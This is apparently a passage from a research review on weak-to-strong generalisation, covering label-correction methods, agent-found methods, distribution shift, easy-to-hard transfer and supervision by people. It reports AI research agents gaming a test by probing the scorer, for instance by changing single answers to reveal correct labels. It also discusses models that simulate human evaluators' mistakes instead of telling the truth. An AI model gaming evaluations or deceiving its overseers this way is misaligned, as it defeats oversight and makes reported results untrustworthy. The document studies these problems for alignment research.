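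EleutherAI tried two other variants, one that used the student's probability without rounding it to 0 or 1 and one that trained only on examples about which the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the standard loss. Yao, Yang and colleagues found that the confidence loss slightly improved results with GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data. They used a smaller α of 0.2 because their batches were small.

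The student's own answers are useful only if the student has already learned what the teacher is meant to teach. Somerstep and colleagues could not change the loss for the GPT models they were training to talk like a pirate, so they approximated the change by giving each question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the untuned student. This made the trained model's answers more accurate but less like a pirate's. The untuned student's answers contained the right facts but none of the style, so including them in training weakened the influence of both the teacher's errors and its pirate style.

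### Overruling only when the student knows the answer

The confidence loss trains the student towards its own answers on every question, including those it gets wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to use the student's answers only when they are likely to be right. They have the student answer questions from ARC, a science dataset with known answers, and train a classifier on the student's features to predict whether it will answer correctly. On the new task, they replace the weak label with the student's own answer if the classifier puts the chance of a correct answer above 80%. Otherwise, they keep the weak label but adjust it slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

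The student was Qwen-14B, and the table gives its PGR:

| Teacher and dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

With GPT-2's labels on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its teacher. The student had reached only 65.9% accuracy with plain training, so many of the predictions that the loss reinforced were probably wrong. The selective method outperformed both plain training and the confidence loss in every comparison.

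However, the selective method also uses correct labels from ARC, which the other two do not. Lang, Huang and Li trained another student and its classifier on the same data, but did not let the classifier choose any labels. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, this student's PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. So the extra training alone accounts for between a third and three quarters of the selective method's improvement over plain training.

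The classifier that decides when the student should overrule its teacher also has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often a classifier trained on ARC gives a higher score to a question that the student can answer than to one that it can't. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier scored 89% on SciQ, which is also about science, but 64% on a harder test of commonsense reasoning and 48% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%.

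### Methods found by AI agents

The largest search for remedies so far is Anthropic's automated study. Wen and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, and the test included questions from datasets that neither model had trained on. The four earlier methods that the researchers tuned were:

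- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the teacher's confident labels
- drawing on the student's own judgements without using the teacher
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23, against 0.97 for the agents' best method. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings as they worked. The research took five days, or 800 hours across all agents, and cost about $18,000. Agents assigned different research directions did better than agents given none, which soon settled on similar ideas.

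Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| How the method treats the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|
| Gives more weight to labels that agree with a pattern in the student's features, then trains the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two responses swap places | 0.93 |
| Estimates when the teacher is unreliable and combines its labels with the student's judgement | 0.78 |
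| Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's features | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the teacher's more confident half, then on everything at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Softens the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

Several of these resemble the methods above. The fourth starts with a filter but later returns to the discarded examples, so the hard ones aren't permanently lost. The third takes its name from overlap density and works much like the filters that failed for EleutherAI, but it keeps far fewer examples and combines several signals, and the agents could use the test score to adjust it.

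The second method is the clearest example of treating the weak labels as evidence instead of as answers. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the untuned student which response is better, using several wordings and both orders. Its average preference serves as a first estimate of the truth.
2. Estimate the teacher's error rates. These can vary between examples, depending on the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.
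3. Combine the student's estimate with the weak label by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then use its improved predictions to repeat the calculation. The method does this twice.

Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B, and the teacher picks the better response 70% of the time on examples like this one. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the new label gives A a 63% chance. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, A's chance would fall to 17%. If the teacher were right half the time, it would stay at 80%.

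Because the error rates depend on the example, this method can discount the teacher's labels on a kind of question it gets wrong, even if those labels are consistent. It can't detect mistakes that both models share. If the student assigns B an 80% chance of being better and the teacher also picks B, the new label raises that chance to 90%, whether or not B is better.

### How far the agents' results carry over

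The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also guided their choice of methods. Some exploited this by training with many random seeds and keeping the best result, or by changing the answer to a single question to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

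Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the score of 0.97. Wen and colleagues tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. Even on coding, where its PGR fell to 0.47, it did about twice as well as the researchers' best method. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code.

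This kind of search needs a score that depends on correct answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies later agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to problems such as deception and flattery, and again uses fixed tests to judge remedies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where people must judge the research themselves, agents are likely to produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. The reviewers would then be in the position of the weak teacher.

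Anthropic's trial on its production model Claude Sonnet 4 used data on which chat responses people find more helpful. According to the announcement, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it used the method that estimates the teacher's error rates, which had scored 0.78. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

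The method failed because the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had put the chance of A at 55% instead of 80%, the new label would give A only a 34% chance, so it would still favour the teacher's answer. Wen and colleagues suspect that the test did not elicit all of the model's knowledge. They had asked it to choose between A and B in a single word, and had not yet tried letting it reason first.

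## Where the gain shrinks or disappears

In most experiments so far, the teacher is a small model instead of a person, it labels questions much like those it learned from, and the answers are short. When one of these conditions changes, the student may gain little or end up worse than its teacher.

### When the data is unfamiliar to the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied a teacher that labels images unlike those it was trained on. The teacher, AlexNet, had learned from ordinary photographs but labelled photographs that had one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise or fog. The student, a simple classifier on DINO's features, was trained on these labels and tested on other photographs with the same corruption.

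The table shows some of the results. The student's accuracy is calculated from the other columns.

| Pictures | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| Altered colour saturation | 45.7% | 51.9% | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 0.10 |
| Altered contrast | 9.2% | 10.3% | 52.0% | 0.03 |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 8.9% | 30.9% | −0.09 |

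Jeon and colleagues also repeated the experiment with teachers whose final layer they had retrained. Averaged over both versions, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions, but on ten of those 11 it was only slightly worse, with an average PGR between 0 and −0.03.

With altered contrast, DINO's features were good enough to support 52% accuracy after training on correct labels, but the student reached only 10%. The low accuracy of the weak labels can't fully explain this gap. Suppose the student has 40 pictures of each of the 1,000 classes, and 10% of the labels are right. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, each class would have about four correct labels, and any particular wrong label would rarely appear more than once. The correct label would usually be the most common. AlexNet's errors must therefore have clustered, probably because it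 gave the same few labels to many different corrupted pictures. Unfamiliar data seems to make a teacher's errors more systematic as well as more frequent, which breaks the assumption that, among similar examples, correct labels outnumber any one wrong label.

Jeon and colleagues found the same problem in data that had changed naturally, using a larger DINO model as the student:

| Images | Change | Teacher | Student | Strong ceiling |
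|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | New camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | New hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Different time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The average PGR was 0.02, whereas the same student recovered about 0.6 of the gap on ordinary photographs. But not every change lowers PGR this much. When a small Qwen model trained on judgements of helpfulness and then labelled responses for harmlessness, its student's PGR was 0.22. A student whose teacher had trained on harmlessness itself had a PGR of 0.23, although it had only a third as many examples.

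Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on the examples that all of them label alike, then learns how much weight to give each teacher, favouring those whose labels it predicts best. With three teachers, its average PGR on the naturally changed images was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a plain average of the teachers. On glass blur, the student still did worse than its teacher. RAVEN usually gave the best teacher the most weight, without using correct labels to find it. Jeon and colleagues' explanation for this depends on the teachers' average already resembling the best teacher. If most of the teachers shared a mistake, the method could instead favour the teachers that made it.

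### Misleading cues and under-represented groups

A change in the data can be harmful even if the teacher has seen every kind of example. Liu et al. use the example of telling cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the background is a useful but misleading cue. Pictures with the unusual background form a minority group, and the teacher and student may train on data with different shares of it.

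Their theorem covers linear models that could both solve the task from the animal alone. The teacher errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's training data and b the share in the student's. Let k be the number of background features the teacher uses, and D the squared distance between the two groups in those features, measured in units of their variance. If the student has unlimited weak labels and none of the teacher's background features, and the groups are equally common in the test, then, apart from a common factor:

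teacher error = 1 + k + D × (½ − a)²

student error = 1 + D × (b − a)²

The table gives the errors for k = 1 and D = 25:

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.06 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 7.06 | 6.06 |

In the second row, the student does worse than its teacher, and more weak labels would not help. With these shares, the student fails whenever D is above 12.5 × k, so this failure requires well-separated groups.

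The reason is that a fitted regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. The teacher's weights for the animal and the background are both slightly wrong, but near that average the mistakes partly cancel. A student without the teacher's background features learns the teacher's answers averaged over the backgrounds in its own data. If the mix of backgrounds differs from that in the teacher's training data, the mistakes no longer cancel. In Dong and colleagues' theory, a teacher's errors in directions the student lacks act like random noise, but here they affect the student's answers consistently, as a systematic error would.

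The last row shows that balancing the student's data, a standard protection against misleading cues, can remove most of the gain if the teacher learned from unbalanced data. Liu et al. found this pattern on four image datasets, using ten pairings of five vision models. When the teacher had trained on the original data, with a minority share of at most 5%, the average gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. It was positive on all four datasets when the student's data had the same minority share as the teacher's. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the average gain instead rose as the student's data became more balanced.

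Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with a wrong label less heavily, partly repaired the damage. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the student's data was balanced but the teacher's wasn't, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

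### Wide gaps in capability

Burns and colleagues found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the gain nearly disappeared in chess but not on language tasks. They did not determine why. The only chess games in the models' pretraining data were by players rated 1800 or higher, so the largest models could probably already find better moves than a very weak teacher could provide.

The training also differed. Chess students made five passes through their data without early stopping, and each label was a single move. Students on language tasks made two passes, used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, and learned from probabilities that recorded the teacher's confidence. Longer training on labels that omitted this confidence may have led the chess students to copy more mistakes. This can't explain the poor results on reward modelling, where students made only one pass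 and the labels were probabilities. Human preferences may not be prominent in the student's features, since extra training on the conversations helped.

Since training on chess puzzles had worked better when the gap between supervisor and student was small, Burns and colleagues replaced one large step with three smaller ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. When the smallest model supervised the student directly, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with intermediate models it kept rising.

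Suppose the teacher scores 30% and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 50% and 60%. If training the largest model directly on the teacher's labels recovers 5% of the gap, it scores 31.5%. If the teacher instead trains the smallest model, each model trains the next, and each step recovers 40% of its gap, the three models score 34%, 40.4% and 48.2%. This calculation assumes each student corrects inherited errors as easily as new ones. That is doubtful, because the errors that survive one student are those its features could express, and the next model in the family may have similar features.

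In preliminary tests, intermediate models helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues expected this because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller steps would help less.

### Training on easy questions alone

Many teachers are reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. One way to avoid their errors is to train the student only on easy questions with correct answers and hope that it also improves on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

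In an encouraging early result, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data could do as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*). They add that easy data can be the better choice, because hard data costs more and contains more wrong labels.

In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, training on puzzles rated below 900 or 1200 often helped with puzzles rated up to 1500 or more, but not with the hardest ones.

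A later study measured difficulty more finely and found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models to rate every question in six datasets. They used a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels, trained a model on the correct answers at one level and tested it on the others. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

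Training mostly helped on difficulty levels close to the training level. The benefit shrank at more distant levels, where accuracy often fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on nearby levels, but its accuracy dropped quickly on the harder half. Transfer was better on GSM8K for Qwen models, but not for Llama models.

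The results differ partly because the studies define difficulty in different ways. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found to be only weakly related to how hard questions are for models. A set of questions that are easy for people can therefore include many that are hard for a model. Difficulty for the model is probably the better measure for studying how generalisation works. But human supervisors can reliably label questions they find easy, so the more hopeful result, from Hase and colleagues, may be closer to the practical problem.

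The small training sets, with about 75 to 1,200 questions per level, are another reason for caution. The models had also already learned to follow instructions. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains why the best difficulty rises with the amount of data. Easy examples may be too unlike the test questions, but hard examples can require larger changes to the model, which a small dataset does not support well.

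The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every method improved results on the complex problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which most weak-to-strong experiments use.

### Errors in long answers

A wrong label on a two-choice question gives the student only the wrong answer, but a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can also contain correct steps. If a teacher gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, about 40% of its ten-step solutions contain a mistake, but most of the steps in those solutions are still correct. A student that imitates them therefore learns some sound reasoning along with the errors. However, a single early error can make the final answer wrong, and a student that avoids its teacher's mistake can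 still make a different one.

Results on such tasks vary widely. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, plain training recovered only 7% of one performance gap on GSM8K. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), however, reports large gains for students with 7 to 32 billion parameters, taught by models with as few as half a billion. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and then performed far better than either model had alone.

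A likely reason is that the teachers in the second study demonstrated a useful method as well as answers. They wrote out extended reasoning, and a student could adopt this method while using its own knowledge for each step. This would be elicitation, and it requires the teacher to be better than the untrained student at the method, even if it is worse at the mathematics.

Wrong answers can also be easier to detect when they vary. *SwS* (2025) used a generally weaker teacher to answer new mathematics problems for a student trained by reinforcement learning, then removed the problems on which the student consistently disagreed with the teacher. This removed many wrong labels because the student rarely reached the same wrong answer as the teacher, and training on the remaining problems improved the student. The filter depends on the two models making different mistakes. It also discards problems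 that the teacher gets right but the student never solves.

*Allspark* (2026) does not train the strong model. It trains a weak model to reason through problems by taking turns with a frozen copy of itself, then replaces the copy with a stronger model. The stronger model's accuracy improved in various settings. Because its parameters never change, it cannot permanently learn the weak model's errors, although a wrong step from the weak model could still mislead it on a particular problem.

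### Human supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be easier than the problem they represent. One is that the pretraining data may already contain the answers. Pretraining text can contain human-level answers but may not contain superhuman ones. A future model might acquire superhuman abilities another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and weak labels may be less effective at eliciting them.

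DINO was pretrained without labels, which rules this out for the AlexNet experiment. But when Jeon and colleagues used one of the same pairs of models, its gain disappeared on many kinds of corrupted pictures. The best evidence for a gain without help from pretraining data therefore applies only to pictures familiar to the teacher.

The other limit is that future models may be very good at predicting human errors. Burns and colleagues cite an argument by Christiano and colleagues (2022) that a model trained on human judgements might become a "human simulator", which reports what a person would say instead of what is true. A simulator gives the same answers as a truthful model wherever people are right, but it matches the training labels better where people make predictable mistakes.

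Suppose people label 1,000 two-choice questions and get 5% of them wrong in a predictable way. A model that perfectly simulates the labellers gives the full set of labels a probability close to 1. A model that allows for errors by giving each true answer a probability of 95% gives that set a probability of about 1 in 2²⁸⁶. The student will learn to give the true answers only if something other than the labels favours them by a factor of more than 2²⁸⁶. With 10,000 such labels, the exponent would be ten times as large.

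Supervisors could try to avoid this by labelling only questions they are sure to get right. Both rules would then match every label, so the labels could not favour either one. The rules would differ only on questions the supervisors cannot judge, which are the ones they need the model for.

One reply is that training can favour the truth because it is simpler. To tell the truth about a program, a model only has to know whether it works, but to predict a reviewer's verdict, the model also has to know which faults the reviewer would miss. Burns and colleagues similarly expect the intended concept to be natural for a strong model, so fine-tuning would not have to change the model much to elicit it. They also mention John Wentworth's (2020) hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which are easier to elicit.

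This reply is strongest if the student has to learn both rules from scratch. But if pretraining has already given the student a good model of human judgement, fine-tuning only has to select one of two existing abilities. The truth might then have little advantage, as when Burns and colleagues put the teacher's answer in the prompt.

Even a real advantage in simplicity has a fixed size, while each predictable error adds evidence for the simulator. In the example, 50 errors produce the factor of 2²⁸⁶, or nearly six doublings per error. At that rate, about 175 errors would cancel an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Random human mistakes do not add such evidence, because a simulator cannot predict them either. The argument suggests that limiting predictable errors matters more than collecting more labels, though it does not show that a student must become a simulator.

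Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a student can behave well in areas where its teacher has knowledge and badly where the teacher has none. Human supervisors would struggle to notice this because they could check the student only in areas they understand.

A student that passes such checks might still fail in use. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain accurate while another model is trained to score highly on it. The ordinary test uses responses from the same source as the training data, whereas reinforcement learning would push the other model towards responses that the reward model overrates, including any that exploit errors copied from the reward model's teacher.
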